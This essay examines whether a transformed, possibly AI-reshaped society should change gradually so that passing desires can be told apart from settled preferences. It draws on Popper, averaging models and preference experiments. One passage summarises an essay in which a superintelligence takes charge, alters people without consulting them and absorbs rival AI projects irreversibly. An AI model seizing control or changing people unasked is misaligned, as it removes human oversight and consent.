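# Gradual or Sudden Transition to a Transformed World, and Whether Slow Change Lets Human Preferences Settle

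## What the proposal says and where it comes from

Gradual transition is the proposal that, when somebody has the power to transform a society, it should change in small steps with time between them. Supporters argue that people's wishes fluctuate and only time shows what they lastingly want. Opponents reply that delay also harms people, or that small steps can lead people somewhere they would never have agreed to go. The question of how fast a society should change is old, but many of those who now discuss it have advanced artificial intelligence in mind.

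Suppose an AI system could reorganise the whole economy and was willing to do what people ask. Everyone is asked what they want at the end of a bad week, and a large majority, being tired, say they never want to work again. The system could abolish work within days. It could also shorten the working week by an hour each year, asking each time whether people want to lose another hour, and stop when they no longer do. Nobody, including the people themselves, knows in advance when that will be.

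Suddenly granting a wish can cause harm even when people want it steadily. In a discussion titled *Alignment paradox and a request for harsh criticism*, a commenter imagines a trusted AI that cures premature death from disease and accident. Few people would object to the aim, but the healthcare and insurance industries vanish overnight, the economy collapses and a great many people starve. The commenter doesn't expect this to happen, and offers it as an example of what a suddenly granted wish might bring. Slower change would help in that case by leaving time to retrain nurses and wind down insurers. The proposal is mainly about a different problem, illustrated by the Friday wish. Even if the system abolished work with perfect care and no side effects, people would be stuck with something they wanted for a weekend.

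A *desire* is what a person wants at a given moment, including wants caused by passing influences. A *settled preference* is a ranking of outcomes that a person keeps over time and after experiencing the options. A *fluctuation* is a temporary departure of desire from settled preference. *Drift* is a change in the settled preference itself that shows no tendency to reverse. *Adaptation* is the movement of preferences towards whatever situation a person is in.

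Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, make a similar distinction for the moral judgments that developers collect from people to guide AI systems. The usual methods treat those judgments as fixed. Keswani and colleagues argue that a system should follow legitimate changes in a person's moral reasoning and ignore changes that come from things like lapses of attention. The two can look identical from outside, because in both cases the person said one thing in March and another in June.

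Time alone doesn't correct a preference that rests on a mistake. Someone who wants to move to the coast because they wrongly believe the winters there are mild will want it just as much next year. Spending a winter there would correct the desire, which is why the definition of a settled preference mentions experience as well as time.

### Four things that "gradual" can mean

People who agree that change should be gradual often mean different things by "gradual", and these differences affect almost every argument on the subject.

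Some people use "gradual" and "sudden" to describe the growth of AI *capability*, which is what a system is able to do, whether or not anyone is allowed to use it. *MIRI Conversations: Technology Forecasting and Gradualism* summarizes a 2021 debate about this growth between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers on AI risk. In Christiano's "soft takeoff", investment and capability ramp up continuously, without huge jumps, and the economy is already growing extremely fast by the time AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can match people across most intellectual work) arrives. In Yudkowsky's "hard takeoff", the arrival of AGI is a sudden change of phase. "Gradual" here means "without jumps", but growth without jumps can still be very fast, and people living through it might not have time to form opinions.

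Others mean the pace of *deployment*, which is putting a system to use outside its developer's tests. A developer could finish a very capable system and then release its uses one at a time over decades. The Friday case is an example, since the system could do everything at once but doesn't. OpenAI also supports a gradual transition, but means something closer to releasing increasingly capable systems early and repeatedly. Holding back can also be risky because it can create an *overhang*, which is unused capacity, such as computing power, that allows a sudden jump once the restraint ends.

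*Step size* is how much of the world changes before anyone consults people again. It is easy to confuse with *pace*, which is how much changes per unit of time, whatever the size of the steps. An invented example separates them. A country wants to cut the working week from 40 hours to 20:

| Plan | Size of each step | Number of steps | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour off every six months | 1 hour | 20 | 10 years |
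| Ten hours off every five years | 10 hours | 2 | 10 years |
| One hour off every week | 1 hour | 20 | 20 weeks |

The two ten-year plans have the same pace, but one includes twenty consultations and the other has two. The twenty-week plan also has twenty small steps, but almost none of the benefit, because one gloomy winter could affect all twenty answers and the last hour would be cut before anyone had lived with a shorter week for half a year.

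*Reversibility* is whether people can undo a change, and how hard that would be. Small steps don't guarantee it, and large steps don't rule it out. A city can close its whole centre to cars for a month and then reopen it. Publishing the weights of an AI model (the numbers that make up the trained system) takes a company minutes, but it can't recall the copies afterwards. *Lock-in* is when a state of affairs has become practically impossible to change. The shorter working week might become locked in gradually. Going back from 39 hours to 40 is easy, but going back from 20 would be much harder once a generation has arranged its families and towns around the free time.

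### How people have put the proposal

Much of the case for small steps does not depend on a theory of preference. If a lot of something is good, a little is usually good too, and if a lot is bad, a little does less harm. So someone considering a radical change can go a tenth or a fifth of the way, look at the result, and continue only if it seems worth it. Even an all-or-nothing change can often be introduced gradually, for instance by applying it to a few randomly chosen cases and then to more.

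Some changes can't be made in very small steps. A programmer who could alter only three characters at a time would usually break the program. Very small steps are also hard to judge. If happiness rises in the year the working week is shortened by an hour, the cause may be the shorter week or a warm summer. A step has to be big enough, or last long enough, for its effect to stand out from other influences. Caution also delays the benefits of good changes.

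The averaging argument for gradual change resembles gradient descent, the method engineers use to train neural networks, the kind of program behind current AI. They measure how wrong the network's output is, adjust its internal numbers very slightly to reduce the error, and repeat this an enormous number of times. Each adjustment is usually based on a small random sample of the data. Any one sample misleads a little, but over many small adjustments the misleading parts largely cancel out. In the argument for gradual change, people's moods take the place of the samples. The analogy is weak in one respect, because training data ordinarily stay the same while the network changes, but people change as the world does.

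A related rule for whoever first controls a very powerful AI is to ask for the smallest improvement with the lowest risk, and to use each improvement to get into a better position for the next decision. This rule tries to minimise two things at once. Two possible steps are hardly ever exactly equal in size, so a planner who always took the smallest would almost never compare risks. It seems better to set a limit on step size and then choose the safest option within it. Occasionally a step above the limit would be safer, and the planner would have to rule it out. Someone who doubts their own judgment of risk might accept that drawback.

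*My Specific Singularity Timeline to Utopia*, an essay on LessWrong, an online forum for discussion of AI and rationality, gives a much more vivid, year-by-year version. AI capabilities advance rapidly in the late 2020s, and in 2030 a superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability) called Crescendo takes charge. It relieves the most urgent suffering at once: cancers retreat, wars halt in ceasefires, and factory farming ends within a day. Then it slows down to preserve what the essay calls normality, because "too high a rate of change is corrosive". Deep suffering fades over the following year and poverty over about five years, and expansion into space begins after about ten. Every being eventually receives a guaranteed share of resources, which starts small and grows slowly, perhaps to as much as a solar system. The essay leaves open what minds will finally choose, including the possibility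 that nearly all of them settle on some form of pure pleasure, if they reach that conclusion "through more experience".

That last phrase is the closest the timeline comes to the idea that time reveals what people want, and the averaging argument is at most implied. The slowness protects a feeling of continuity, and for the first years Crescendo hardly consults anybody. People barely notice the switch to lab-grown meat, so they don't judge it. Some early changes alter the people themselves: the depressed wake up slightly happier each day and the cruel slowly stop hurting others. While daily life changes gradually, rival AI projects quietly fail or merge into Crescendo. This quickly settles the largest question, who runs the world, and as far as one can tell the result can't be reversed. The timeline is therefore gradual in deployment and step size, but not at all gradual in capability.

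A planner who favors urgent relief followed by slow redesign could hold a public discussion between the two, so that the worst things stop before everyone talks about what they want the future to be. The discussion could also come first, which respects people's right to decide but lets the worst things continue while they deliberate. It's not obvious which order is better. Even relief requires some assumptions about what people want, though these are presumably safer for ending disease than for redesigning work.

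Yudkowsky's essay *Free to Optimize* gives a reason for slowness that would hold even if people's wishes never fluctuated. People want to actually steer their own lives, not just believe they do. He therefore prefers changing environments to changing people, and suggests that any changes to people happen slowly, at a "eudaimonic rate", from the Greek word for a flourishing life. On this view, a sudden improvement can be a loss even if it exactly matches a person's settled preference, because the person had no part in it.

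*What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, from the research organisation Forethought, also proposes a delay but would use it differently. It recommends aiming for "viatopia", a condition from which society can steer itself towards the best futures and away from terrible ones, rather than working out an ideal end state and heading straight for it. One candidate is a stable world, safe from catastrophe, in which people debate what a good life is. Toby Ord and William MacAskill promoted this idea earlier as the "long reflection". People would learn mostly from argument, rather than by living through changes as in the Friday case. Forethought provisionally lists several features of viatopia, including that a wide variety of futures stays possible, that people become more able and willing to reflect on their values, and that society is stable enough that nobody can easily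 overturn the arrangement. That stability is a mild form of lock-in, though it is meant to keep other things open.

So the averaging argument is mostly implicit in these texts. It is closest to explicit in the common advice to move slowly when opinion is swinging between extremes, which makes most sense if the swings will cancel out. Keswani and colleagues state outright that some changes in what people say are noise, but they are writing about how to collect judgments for an AI and don't draw a conclusion about how fast the world should change.

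### Popper's piecemeal engineering

An earlier form of the proposal is the "piecemeal social engineering" that the philosopher Karl Popper defended in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) and *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). Popper's piecemeal engineer changes one institution at a time, such as unemployment insurance or the schools, compares the result with what he expected, and makes corrections. Popper contrasted him with the utopian engineer, who draws a blueprint of the whole society and rebuilds everything to match.

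Popper's main reason for preferring piecemeal reform is that when a government changes everything at once, nobody can tell which measure produced which result, so nobody learns from the failures. He also thought reformers should address the most urgent evils before pursuing any ultimate good, partly because people agree more readily about evils. The LessWrong timeline follows the same order, though its author may not have had Popper in mind. Popper allowed that a long series of piecemeal reforms might add up to a large change, such as a change in a society's class structure.

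He also saw that people's wishes can change. Rebuilding a society takes a long time, and the blueprint may not look ideal to the successors of the people who drew it, in which case the plan loses its purpose halfway through. Planners can hide this problem by moulding people to fit the new society. If anyone dislikes living in it, that is then taken to show only that they are not yet fit for it, so the experiment can't be shown to have failed.

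Popper's engineer needs complaints and a government that listens to them, but Popper doesn't argue that wishes vary around a lasting average. Charles Lindblom's essay *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959) applied a related approach to public administration and came a little closer to the question of preferences. Lindblom thought officials find out what they value by choosing between policies that differ slightly, and can't rank their values in the abstract beforehand. Karl Polanyi and Alvin Toffler also wrote about the pace of change, but they worried more about whether people could adjust to it.

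### The argument in six premises

The full argument from fluctuating desires to gradual change needs roughly the following six premises. Probably few of its supporters would accept all six, and a person can favour slow change while rejecting several of them, as the reason given in *Free to Optimize* shows.

1. A desire at any moment is a settled preference plus a fluctuation. The tired majority would like less work on most days, and none at all on a bad Friday. This takes for granted that the settled preference is already there underneath. A rival view is that people work out what they want partly by living, so that on many questions about a transformed world there is nothing yet for their moods to fluctuate around.

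2. Fluctuations cancel over time. Tired Fridays have to balance energetic Mondays. They won't if some influence always pushes the same way, as a permanent advertising campaign does, or if a whole population shares a mood that lasts ten years.

3. Small steps make the world follow the average and not the moment. For this the gap between consultations has to be long compared with a mood. Taking an hour off the working week every week fails the test, however small an hour is.

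4. The change does not itself move preferences in ways that people would reject. The last few words carry a lot of weight. People are often glad to have had their values changed, by a friendship or a good teacher, and what they resist seems to be a process they distrust more than the size of the change. So the premise doesn't forbid influence. But it does need some way of telling which influences people would reject, and it needs people's judgment on that to be worth something after the influence has done its work.

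5. People can stop the steps or undo them. A yearly vote on the next hour is useless if the system will go ahead anyway, or if last year's hour can't come back.

6. If people approve each step, they approve the result. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Small Change Good, Big Change Bad*, describes a pattern that he considers the standard debate about change. Some people look at the small changes and either like them or aren't bothered enough to do what reversing them would take. Others imagine the trend going on until it adds up to something large and disturbing, and they want a stronger response now. He finds the pattern in arguments over immigration, fertility and the genetic modification of humans. Both camps may be right about what they are looking at, and in that case approval of the steps doesn't settle the matter of the sum.

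Longer gaps between steps give moods more time to cancel out, but they also give people more time to get used to the last step before anyone asks about the next. If a survey finds that people are content with a thirty-hour week five years after it was introduced, we can't tell from the survey alone whether they wanted it all along or adapted to it.

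## How averaging over time separates lasting preferences from passing desires

People who are content with a thirty-hour week may simply have got used to it. If we set this aside for now and assume that a person's settled preference doesn't depend on the state of the world, averaging has its best chance of working. It can still fail, mainly because moods last and people share them.

### Averaging one person's answers

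Suppose someone's settled preference is a 30-hour working week. After a bad night, they say they want 24 hours. The next day they say 33. These numbers, like those in all the small models that follow, are invented only to illustrate the mechanism.

Each answer is the settled preference plus a fluctuation (premise 1). The *variance* of the fluctuations, s², is the average of their squares. Its square root, s, is the *standard deviation*, which is roughly the size of a typical fluctuation. In this example, s is 5 hours.

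If one day's mood is no guide to the next day's, the average of n answers has an error variance of

s²/n

The variances of independent quantities add, so the total of n independent fluctuations, each with variance s², has variance ns². Dividing the total by n to get an average divides the variance by n², leaving s²/n. One answer is typically off by 5 hours, an average of 25 answers by 1 hour, and an average of 100 by half an hour, so most of the gain in accuracy comes in the first few weeks of asking.

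But moods usually last longer than a day. Let r be the correlation between one day's fluctuation and the next day's, where 0 means no connection and 1 means that the mood never changes. Then n answers carry about as much information as

n(1 − r)/(1 + r)

independent ones, provided they cover many moods. With r = 0.9, a mood loses half its strength in about a week, and 100 daily answers are worth only about five independent ones. Asking more often doesn't help. Someone who asked every hour for the same 100 days would collect 2,400 answers, but each would be so similar to the last that they would still be worth about five. What counts is how many moods come and go while the asking continues. With r = 0.99, half of a mood is still there after ten weeks, and a whole year of daily answers is worth about two independent ones.

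Averaging doesn't remove a constant bias. If permanent advertising for leisure takes 3 hours off every answer, the average settles at 27 hours instead of 30, however long anyone waits. The error variance still shrinks over time, so the wrong number looks more and more certain.

### Moods that a whole population shares

It matters that the Friday wish came at the end of a week that was bad for everybody. If people had their bad weeks at different times, the gloomy and cheerful answers would cancel out in a poll of the whole country on a single day, and there would be no need to average over time.

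To see how much sharing matters, split the variance into c, the part of the fluctuation that everyone has in common on a given day, and i, the part peculiar to each person. The average of N people's answers that day has an error variance of

c + i/N

A bigger survey reduces the error from moods that vary independently between people, but not the error from moods everyone shares. If just a tenth of the variance in mood is common to everyone, a survey of a million people is about as accurate as a survey of ten people whose moods are independent.

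Fashions and panics are mostly errors that many people share at the same time. After a widely reported plane crash, nearly everybody becomes more afraid of flying in the same week, because they read the same news and talk to each other about it. Surveying more people that week doesn't average out the error.

Only time can remove it, and the time has to be much longer than a public mood lasts. If public moods last about ten years, a country that takes 22 years over a change will go through two or three of them, which is a very small sample. In the fourth year of a ten-year mood, nobody can tell whether it is a fluctuation or drift, because it hasn't had time to reverse.

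This narrows the case for slowness in collective decisions. Private moods already average out in a large electorate, so waiting mainly protects against shared moods, and consultations should be spaced as far apart as those moods last. A person deciding about their own life can't average over other people, so they need time for both private and shared moods to pass.

### Small steps as a running average

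Gradual change averages people's desires over time without anyone having to calculate the average. Suppose that each day the world moves a fraction h of the way towards what people want that day. If the working week is 40 hours, people want 20 today and h is 0.1, the week falls by a tenth of the gap, to 38 hours. If they want 34 tomorrow, it falls again, to 37.6. With h = 1, the week would have dropped to 20 hours and gone back up to 34 a day later.

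The state of the world is then a weighted average of past desires. With h = 0.1, the latest desire counts for 10%, the one before it for 9%, the one before that for 8.1%, and so on.

How far does such a world stay from a fixed settled preference? Each step keeps 1 − h of the old error and adds h times the new fluctuation. If V is the variance of the error, then after many steps V is the same before and after a step, so V = (1 − h)²V + h²s². Solving for V gives

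V = hs²/(2 − h)

When moods are correlated from day to day, this variance is multiplied by (1 + r(1 − h))/(1 − r(1 − h)). The following table uses s² = 1, so a variance of 1 is the error from acting only on the latest mood.

| Fraction h per step | Lasting variance, independent moods | Lasting variance, r = 0.9 | Steps to close 90% of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 4 |
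| 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.68 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 0.053 | 0.50 | 22 |
| 0.02 | 0.010 | 0.16 | 114 |

With h = 0.1 and independent moods, fluctuations of 5 hours move the working week only a little over an hour from the settled preference. If moods last a week, the same small daily steps pass about half of the variance in moods on to the working week. Premise 3 therefore depends on the gap between steps as much as on their size. To bring that share back down to 0.053, the steps must be far enough apart for moods to pass in between, so 22 steps may take 22 months or 22 years.

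Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how long a step lasts. Suppose that harm grows with the square of the distance between the world and the settled preference, and that the world starts 10 hours away from it. Small steps of h = 0.1 then do more total harm than jumping to each new desire for the first 17 steps, and less from the 18th onwards. If a step takes a day, few people would mind the wait. If it takes a year, many people who are old when the change begins will die before small steps become the less harmful choice overall.

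It seems possible to do better by starting with larger steps and making them smaller later. Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro studied this kind of procedure in *A Stochastic Approximation Method* (1951). They wanted to find the level of an input, such as a dose, at which the average response reaches a target, when every trial has a random error. They proved that repeated corrections close in on the right level if the steps shrink at a suitable rate. The steps must add up to infinity, because otherwise the process might stop short of a distant target. The sum of their squares must be finite so that the random errors die away.

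Steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meet both conditions, and they make the world exactly equal to the plain average of all desires so far. But the first step goes all the way to whatever people want on the first day. Starting the series at 1/10 avoids this. It then takes 81 steps to close 90% of the gap, and by that point the error variance is down to 0.01 and still falling. A constant h of 0.1 meets the first condition but not the second, so its error variance never falls below 0.053.

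The essay *arguments for and against gradual change* (2025) suggests going a tenth or a fifth of the way at a time, which completes the change in five to ten equal steps. Equal steps finish the change sooner than steps that each cover a tenth of what remains. But they don't get smaller as the world approaches what people want, so they average out moods only if people keep stopping and reversing the steps.

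For averaging to work, the world must also be able to change in both directions. Suppose the working week can get shorter but never longer. Tired days then shorten it and energetic days do nothing, so the effects of people's moods don't cancel, even though the moods themselves do. If the week starts at the settled 30 hours, with h = 0.1 and independent moods of 5 hours, a rough calculation puts it near 25 hours after two months and near 21 after a year, while the settled preference stays at 30.

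### When the settled preference moves

Robbins and Monro's guarantee supposes that the target stays where it is. Real preferences drift as people grow older or have children, and sometimes for no reason that anybody can name. Let the settled preference move each day by a small random amount with variance q and no tendency to return. Someone who estimates today's preference from the average of the last n answers then has an error variance of

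s²/n + q(n − 1)(2n − 1)/(6n)

The first term is the leftover mood, and it falls as n grows. The second term rises, because old answers describe a preference that the person no longer has. With s² = 1 and q = 0.01, drift over 100 days is typically as large as one mood, and the results look like this:

| Answers averaged (n) | Error variance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.21 |
| 17 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.34 |
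| 300 | 1.00 |

Averaging about √(3s²/q) answers is most accurate, which is 17 in this example. Averaging 300 answers is as inaccurate as asking once. Someone who only knows that averaging removes noise will therefore average too many.

The same thing happens to a world that moves in small steps. With this amount of drift, h = 0.1 leaves a lasting error variance of about 0.095, close to the best that any constant h can do. A more cautious choice, h = 0.01, leaves 0.50. If preferences are drifting quickly, the world should move faster, because a slow world is always adjusting to what people used to want. People usually conclude the opposite when they hear that preferences are unstable.

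All of this assumes that the world should follow drift in people's preferences. Sometimes it clearly should, as when a person becomes a parent and wants different working hours. The case is less clear when the drift comes from manipulation or from the present world itself, and these formulas don't distinguish those kinds of drift from others.

Different decisions also call for different amounts of averaging. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (Konya, Turan and colleagues, 2023), which discusses how governments and powerful AI systems might follow what humanity wants, distinguishes stable wants, such as that killing people should remain wrong, from quickly changing ones, such as whether the current government should stay in power. It suggests that a legislature might concentrate on the stable wants, because it makes a few lasting policies at a time. An AI agent that takes millions of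 actions a minute might need to know both kinds. This seems broadly right, since a person's mood tonight can help decide what music to play this evening but is a poor guide to how long the working week should be.

Konya and colleagues' suggested measure of stability, the average size of a want's rate of change, is less satisfactory because it mixes up fluctuation and drift. A person whose answers jump about daily around a fixed point has a high rate of change, so they count as unstable. Someone whose preference drifts steadily in one direction, each day by a twentieth of the size of a typical mood, counts as much more stable, even though after 200 days it has shifted by ten times that size. A legislature that used this measure might well base its lasting policies on the drifting preference.

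### What people do when asked again

Asking the same people the same question at different intervals can separate fluctuation from drift. If moods are independent, the difference between two answers k days apart has a variance of 2s² + qk. The 2s² comes from moods and is present even when the gap is short, while the qk comes from drift and grows with the gap. With the numbers used above, the variance is 2.01 after one day, 2.14 after two weeks and 5.65 after a year. The method therefore needs a long study, because drift that would be hard to detect in two weeks can contribute more variance than moods within a year.

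Keswani and colleagues ran a study of this length on moral judgments. They showed people pairs of imaginary kidney patients and asked who should get the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including the years of life a transplant would add, the number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Each session contained 60 pairs. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, with the features in a new order and the patients randomly on the left or the right, so people wouldn't recognise them. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions, and the results cover only them. Those who completed all five sessions took a little over eight days on average.

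Depending on the pair, people departed from their own most common answer about 6% to 20% of the time. The higher figure is worse than it looks, because even someone who tossed a coin for every answer would depart from their own majority only about 34% of the time over six answers, since one side of the coin always comes up at least half the time. Averaging can still help with answers like these. If the departures were independent of each other, the majority of nine answers would miss a person's usual choice about 2% of the time, even where a single answer misses it 20% of the time.

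People wavered most on the pairs in which some features favored one option and some favored the other. A passing mood can change a choice only if the options are nearly tied, which could be reassuring if a wrong choice between them did little harm. But a choice can also be close because a great deal is at stake on each side, as is plausibly the case with kidneys.

Preferences also seemed to drift. Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to each person's 60 answers from each session, then checked how often the models from two sessions predicted the same choice of patient. Agreement fell as the sessions got further apart. The correlation was only −0.12, so the time between sessions explained very little of the disagreement, but moods that passed within a day would not have produced any fall. They also trained a neural network on each person's answers from one session and tested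 it on later ones. For the 153 people whose repeated answers and fitted models were both relatively inconsistent, the network made more mistakes the more questions they had answered since its training, in three of four tests.

The total shift in the weights that these 153 people gave to the different features rose across the sessions, with a correlation of 0.74, but this result is weaker than it appears. The total adds up the shifts from all sessions so far, so it could only go up. An estimate from 60 answers also contains a fair amount of error, so some of the apparent shifts would have occurred even if nobody had changed their mind.

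The most interesting cases for premise 1 are the people who relied more and more on a single feature as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired and taking a shortcut, in which case their earlier answers deserve more weight, or they may have been working out what they thought, in which case their later answers deserve more. A plain average is wrong either way. Researchers can't tell which explanation is true from the choices alone, and Keswani and colleagues conclude that they also need to collect people's reasons.

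Eight days is very short compared with the transformation of a society, and the patients were imaginary. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) followed people for longer and asked about more ordinary things. Its main purpose was to test whether AI assistants notice when a user's preferences have changed, and its simulated users needed realistic rates of change. The 160 participants completed seven surveys over 13 weeks and gave 83,024 ratings in all. In each survey, they rated 52 everyday preferences, from spicy food to taking risks, on a seven-point scale. They also named something new they planned to do in the next two weeks, picked six preferences it might affect, and rated those before the event and again at the following survey.

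For 470 events that took place or were under way, all six ratings were available from both surveys. Two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points after 17.5% of these events (95% confidence interval 13.2% to 21.9%). Any estimate of the percentage of events that change people's preferences depends heavily on the threshold chosen. Here the share is 70% with a threshold of one point, 46% with two points, and under 7% with four.

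Moods alone would move some ratings by three points, so the 17.5% cannot be read as the effect of the events. Li and colleagues left delayed and cancelled events out of this estimate, though they would have made a useful comparison. For a rough calculation, suppose that all ratings vary at random around unchanged preferences, by the same amount for everyone and independently for each of the six. Enough variation to produce the 46% at two points would then produce only about 4% at three points. The actual figure of 17.5% is more than four times as high, so large changes are concentrated in certain people or after certain events. Real shifts after an event would cause this, but so would a bad mood on the day of the second survey that lowers several ratings together, or a few people who rate carelessly.

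The participants were also unusual in that nearly all were under 40 and 87% reported jobs in data annotation or AI training. The repeated ratings of the 52 everyday preferences may eventually be more informative than the events, because they allow comparisons at gaps from two to twelve weeks. Those comparisons are needed to separate the part of the change that grows with time from the part that doesn't.

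### Whether a lasting desire deserves more weight

So far, the fluctuation has been treated as an error. But a person in a passing mood really does want something, and it isn't obvious why getting it should do them less good than fulfilling a lasting desire. Mariqueo-Russell's *Well-being and the Problem of Unstable Desires* (2023) offers a possible reason. The article is about desire theories of well-being, which hold that how well a life goes for the person living it depends entirely on whether their desires are fulfilled.

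A simple version of the theory says that a fulfilled desire benefits someone in proportion to its strength at the moment of fulfilment. Mariqueo-Russell objects that this gives odd results. A driver in a rage may want to shout at another motorist more strongly than they have ever wanted to finish the book they have been writing for years. On the simple view, shouting would do them more good than finishing the book. The view also implies that finishing the book would benefit them much less if their desire to finish it dipped just before the last page.

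Defenders of the simple view can reply that the rage only feels strong, and that the real desire behind it is weak. Mariqueo-Russell accepts that a desire's felt strength and real strength can differ, since people strongly want to keep their jobs but feel little about it on most days. But real strength also fluctuates, so the reply makes the odd cases rarer and doesn't eliminate them.

His own proposal is a "stability-adjusted" theory, in which the benefit of fulfilling a desire depends on its average strength over the whole time the person has it. The longer they have it, the greater the benefit. To stop a faint wish held for forty years from outweighing everything else, he lets each additional period add less than the one before, perhaps eventually nothing.

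If this is right, a planner who follows people's average desires over a long period comes closer to what is good for them than one who follows their mood each day. The theory also implies that, other things being equal, postponing the fulfilment of a desire makes the fulfilment worth more, because the person will have had the desire for longer. Mariqueo-Russell accepts this for a wish such as climbing Everest at some point before one dies. But a thirsty person wants water now, so waiting frustrates that desire as well as their desire to be free of discomfort. Most people who want to work less probably resemble the thirsty person more than the climber, so the theory doesn't justify making them wait.

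The theory also counts two desires the same if they last equally long and have the same average strength, even if one triples in strength before it is fulfilled and the other falls to a third of its original strength. Some people feel that the rising desire should count for more. Mariqueo-Russell replies that its fulfilment may merely feel better, and that desire theories don't measure well-being by feelings, though people may also desire those feelings. Even if this reply is right, a planner who has to predict what people will want next year can't treat the two desires alike, because the rising one may be drifting upwards in the way described earlier, and its latest strength is probably a better guide than its average.

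A brief desire that matters greatly is a harder test. Suppose a hiker is trapped under a rock for ten minutes and wants rescue with a strength of 10. For ten years the same hiker has also wanted a bakery on their street, with a strength of 1. Multiplying strength by minutes gives 100 for the rescue and over five million for the bakery, which is absurd. If duration counts by its square root, the bakery still wins, by about 2,300 to 32. If it counts by its logarithm, the rescue wins by about 23 to 15, which still seems far too close. The result depends almost entirely on how quickly additional time loses its value, which the theory doesn't specify.

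Mariqueo-Russell could answer as he does in the case of thirst. The hiker has wanted to stay alive and out of pain for decades, and the ten minutes under the rock only brought that desire to the surface. A defender might admit that this answer probably doesn't work in every case and clearly fails in some. A man might refuse to see his brother for thirty years, then want to see him in the last hour of his life. No older desire lies behind this new one, and it contradicts what he has long wanted. Yet many people would say that he finally saw the matter clearly in that last hour.

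The averaging argument treats a desire's duration as evidence, because a desire that lasts through many moods is less likely to be a passing mood itself. In the stability-adjusted theory, duration also makes fulfilling the desire more valuable. The case for gradual change needs only the first claim, and duration is not the only possible evidence. The dying man may have just learned something about his brother, or have lost the pride that kept them apart. A planner can also let him have his visit without deciding whether the wish would have lasted, because the visit commits nobody else to anything, whereas abolishing work because of one bad week would change everyone's life for a long time.

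## What people learn about their preferences by living with a change

Averaging can find a settled preference only if one exists. A voter who has worked 40 hours a week all their life may have no view on whether 30 hours would suit them better than 34. They will still give a number in a survey, but they may make it up on the spot. Supporters of small steps can reply that the steps are meant to let people try a shorter week and find out whether they like it.

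Researchers disagree about whether people discover their preferences or construct them. The economist Charles Plott proposed the discovered preference hypothesis in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). It holds that people's first answers to an unfamiliar question are impulsive and full of errors, but that practice and feedback gradually bring out a stable preference. Psychologists such as Paul Slovic hold that people often construct a preference when asked for one, from whatever is at hand, including the wording of the question and the last number they heard.

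It is hard to tell which view is right by watching one person, because their answers become steadier with practice either way. Ammann (2023) argues in *Premise one* that human values are malleable, and suggests that a change of values is genuine only if it could have gone differently. Otherwise the person is just working out a value they already had. A child who hates violence might become a pacifist, or might come to support a strong state that keeps the peace by force, so the early dislike doesn't settle the adult view. For gradual change, the test is whether people with different starting points end up with the same preferences. Economists have run versions of this test in the laboratory.

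### Repeated markets

The evidence for discovery includes experiments on an inconsistency called *preference reversal*. Many people choose a 90% chance of £10 over a 20% chance of £50, yet demand a higher price for the second bet when asked to sell each of them. If they have a settled preference between the two bets, at least one of these answers is a mistake.

Cox and Grether (1996), in *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, had people price bets like these in a repeated auction. Each seller named the lowest price they would accept, and whoever named the lowest sold at the second-lowest price. Sellers had no reason to exaggerate, because their own number didn't set the price they received. Preference reversals were common in the first round, with or without real money. After five rounds, people's prices generally agreed with their choices, and the remaining inconsistencies no longer leaned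 towards overpricing the long shot. When people priced the bets individually instead, the results were similar to the auction's in the first round but not in the fifth.

A few rounds with feedback were enough to remove a well-known error, which seems encouraging for small steps. But *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) offers an explanation in which the error disappears without anyone learning how much they like risk. Cox and Grether's sellers tended to ask for more after seeing high prices and less after seeing low ones. In an auction with more than three sellers, the second-lowest price is below the middle one, so most sellers see a price lower than their own. If they move towards it, their asking prices fall. The price of a long shot can fall further, because a 20% chance of £50 might plausibly be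 worth anything from a few pounds to £20, while a 90% chance of £10 can hardly be worth more than £10.

Loomes and his coauthors call this movement towards uninformative prices *shaping*. They had looked for it earlier, in an experiment reported in *Do anomalies disappear in repeated markets?* (2003). That experiment concerned another well-known inconsistency: people usually demand much more to give something up than they would pay to get it. *The Willingness-To-Accept/Willingness-To-Pay Disparity in Repeated Markets* (Isoni, 2011) gives the typical ratio across 45 studies as 2.6. Loomes and his coauthors ran auctions in which the middle valuation set the price. In some groups most traders had a high-value lottery ticket, and in others most had a low-value one, so the prices that traders saw depended partly on which tickets the rest of their group held. Over six rounds, traders' valuations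 moved towards the prices they saw.

The gap between buying and selling valuations also shrank in those auctions. It generally persisted among the traders as a whole but vanished from the market prices. Loomes and colleagues (2007) explain why prices might improve more than people do. Suppose a ticket is worth £5 to someone who asks £8 for it. If the market price is £6, they miss a sale they would have liked and have a reason to ask for less next time. If the price is £4, they wouldn't have sold anyway, so nothing happens to correct them. Errors therefore tend to have consequences only for people whose valuations are close to the price. However, when Loomes and colleagues controlled for shaping, the gap between buying and selling valuations shrank with repetition but preference reversal did not.

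A yearly vote on the working week would provide even less correction of this kind. One ballot almost never changes the result, so when voters misjudge what they want, their own mistaken votes rarely affect them. They may learn something from living with the majority's choice, but that is a different kind of feedback, and most of these market experiments were not designed to study it.

Tufano (2008), in *Are 'True' Preferences Revealed in Repeated Markets?*, came closer to Ammann's test, and his participants experienced what they were pricing. He randomly assigned 200 students to 32 markets and asked how much money they would want for drinking 60 ml of a mixture of vinegar and Lucozade, a soft drink. Everyone drank a sample first. Each market ran for six rounds, with the middle valuation as the price, and those who had asked for less than the price drank the mixture immediately. The price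 gave people no good reason to change their own valuation, because how much a stranger minds vinegar is a poor guide to how much you will mind it.

The average valuations in the different markets moved apart, whereas they should have stayed about the same if people had been discovering their own tastes. In the first round, differences between markets accounted for 17% of the variation in valuations, about what random assignment alone would produce. By the sixth round they accounted for 57%, while the total variation had fallen by only about a tenth. Students had come to agree more with others in their own market.

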